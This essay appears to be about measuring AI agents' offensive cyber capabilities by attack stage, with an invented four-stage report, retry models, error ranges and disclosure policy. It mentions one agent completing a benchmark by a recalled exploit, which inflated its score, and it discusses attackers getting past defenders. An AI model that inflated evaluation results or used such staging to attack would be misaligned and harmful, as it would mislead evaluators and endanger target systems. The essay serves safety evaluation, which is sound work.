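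Success rates that leave out refusals and success rates that count them as failures are both useful. Liu and colleagues left out 12 attempts on their simulated networks in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to attack. The resulting rate is closer to what someone could achieve if the model didn't refuse, while counting refusals as failures gives a rate closer to what an ordinary user would get. But leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in those attempts as in the others, which could be wrong if it refuses mostly on the hardest stages.

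Evaluators can also use logs to find successes that shouldn't count. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then completed the attack with a different one it recalled. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated Astra's score. This success is weak evidence that Astra could pass the intended stages on an unfamiliar target.

Kirgis and colleagues say that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations, though the methods are imperfect. How much an evaluator needs to read depends on the purpose. A few confirmed cases can be enough to show that an agent sometimes takes a dangerous action. An evaluator who wants to correct a stage success rate has to classify all the attempts, or a random sample of them, because misclassified failures change the result.

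### A reporting scheme

The following invented report covers a four-stage chain. The evaluator made 20 whole runs with a limit of 20 million tokens and 20 with a limit of 100 million. Only one run finished, and it had the higher limit. The table combines the runs at the higher limit with separate tests from prepared states. It leaves out refusals and tool faults, which the evaluator would list separately.

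| Stage | Passed in whole runs | Passed from a prepared state | Where a failure sends the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 20 | not needed | stage 1 |
| 2 | 8 of 16 | 15 of 30 | stage 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 30 | stage 3 |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 30 | stage 3 |

Stage 3 is the bottleneck. The two kinds of test give similar success rates for it, but 1 success in 8 is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 53%, so the similarity is weak evidence that the prepared state was realistic.

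The last column describes the most realistic rule for this target. The attacker keeps the access gained in the first two stages despite later failures, but must repeat stage 3 after failing at stage 4. The evaluator should give evidence for such a rule, for example how long stolen access usually remains valid and how many failures the target tolerates.

With success rates of 80%, 50%, 10% and 80%, the report can then estimate what an attacker with 30 attempts would achieve.

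| Effect of a failure | Chance of completion within 30 attempts | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 34% | 70 |
| Most realistic rule | 86% | 18 |
| Full retention | 93% | 14.5 |

A single run would finish only 3.2% of the time. In this example, the save point after stage 2 provides most of the benefit of full retention, because the many failures at stage 3 no longer require repeating stages 1 and 2.

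These figures need error ranges. Three successes in 30 tests are compatible with a stage 3 success rate from 2% to 27%. Even if the other rates are exactly right, the estimate for full retention could be anywhere from 42% to over 99.9%. Additional tests would improve the estimate much more at stage 3 than at stage 1.

The evaluator should also explain how an attacker would know that each stage had worked. The estimates assume the attacker always gets a clear signal, so they would be too high if the verifier were faulty. Finally, the report should state the token limit for each attempt.

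### Does full retention exaggerate the risk?

Real defenders can detect failures, close accounts and remove an attacker's access, so a figure based on full retention may overstate the risk. Suppose that in the example, one failure in five at stage 3 leads the defender to shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever passing that stage then falls to 36%, so the chance of completing the chain can't exceed 36%, however large the budget.

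The scheme answers part of this objection by giving a realistic estimate alongside the two extremes. Existing tests could help evaluators choose the rule. In its findings on Opus 5, AISI mentions that its ranges record detections without acting on them. An evaluator could use these records to estimate which runs would have ended if a defender had responded at the first alert, or an hour later. This would still be approximate, since an agent that knew defenders were active might behave more carefully. Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by including a simulated defender in some of their networks.

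Evaluators still need to use judgement, because attackers can choose their targets and some targets are far more forgiving than others. An attacker can also improve the agent between attempts, as Wei and colleagues did, so full retention is not a true worst case. Evaluators should present the figure as an estimate for a patient attacker who uses the same agent throughout against a forgiving target.

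### Are stage tests worth their cost?

Stage tests add work to an evaluation, but they can save many whole runs. In the example, an evaluator would need about 750 whole runs to observe stage 4 as often as in the 30 prepared tests.

Preparation is probably the larger expense. Someone has to build and check a realistic starting state for each stage, however much computing power is available. An evaluator with little money could prepare only the suspected bottleneck and rely on whole runs for the other stages. This is reasonable if the whole runs clearly show where the bottleneck is, but there may be a second bottleneck at a later stage that few runs have reached.

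An agent may also pass every stage separately and still fail to combine them. Irregular says such failures are common and that tests of single tasks hide them, leading evaluators to underestimate the risk. For an agent working alone, evaluators seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because hidden failures make the agent look more capable than it is.

Whole runs can reveal this problem only if completions are frequent enough. In the example, 20 runs would produce no completions 52% of the time even if the stages fitted together perfectly. Tests of shorter sequences, like Irregular's tests of single branches, are more informative. If 100 agents start at stage 3 and continue to stage 4 when they succeed, about eight should pass both stages. If one or none did, that would be strong evidence that the results of stage 3 are often unusable at stage 4.

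This works well for problems between neighbouring stages, but it can miss an agent that loses track of its plan only after many hours. Detecting that failure requires long runs. The failure hinders an attacker less if they start a fresh agent at each stage and give it the information it needs.

### Could stage results help attackers?

Attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use at each stage, where an agent will probably need human help and which defences to avoid. Evaluators already withhold some information for similar reasons. Irregular left out technical details of the flaws Astra discovered because some may still be present in systems people use. OpenAI keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private but has shared them with selected outside experts for feedback.

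The same division could work for stage results. The public version would number the stages without describing them and give the success rates, sample sizes, retry rules and completion estimates. Government institutes and other trusted reviewers would also receive the logs, the starting states and a description of each stage. Readers of the public version could repeat the calculations and see whether the risk depends on one bottleneck.

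Outsiders would have to trust the reviewers on whether the starting states were realistic and whether the evaluator had divided the attack sensibly. Even with the stages numbered rather than named, an attacker who recognised the chain could see which model was best at the bottleneck if several developers published results for it. For such a chain, it would be safer to publish only the completion estimates and keep the stage rates for reviewers, although outsiders could then no longer check the calculation.
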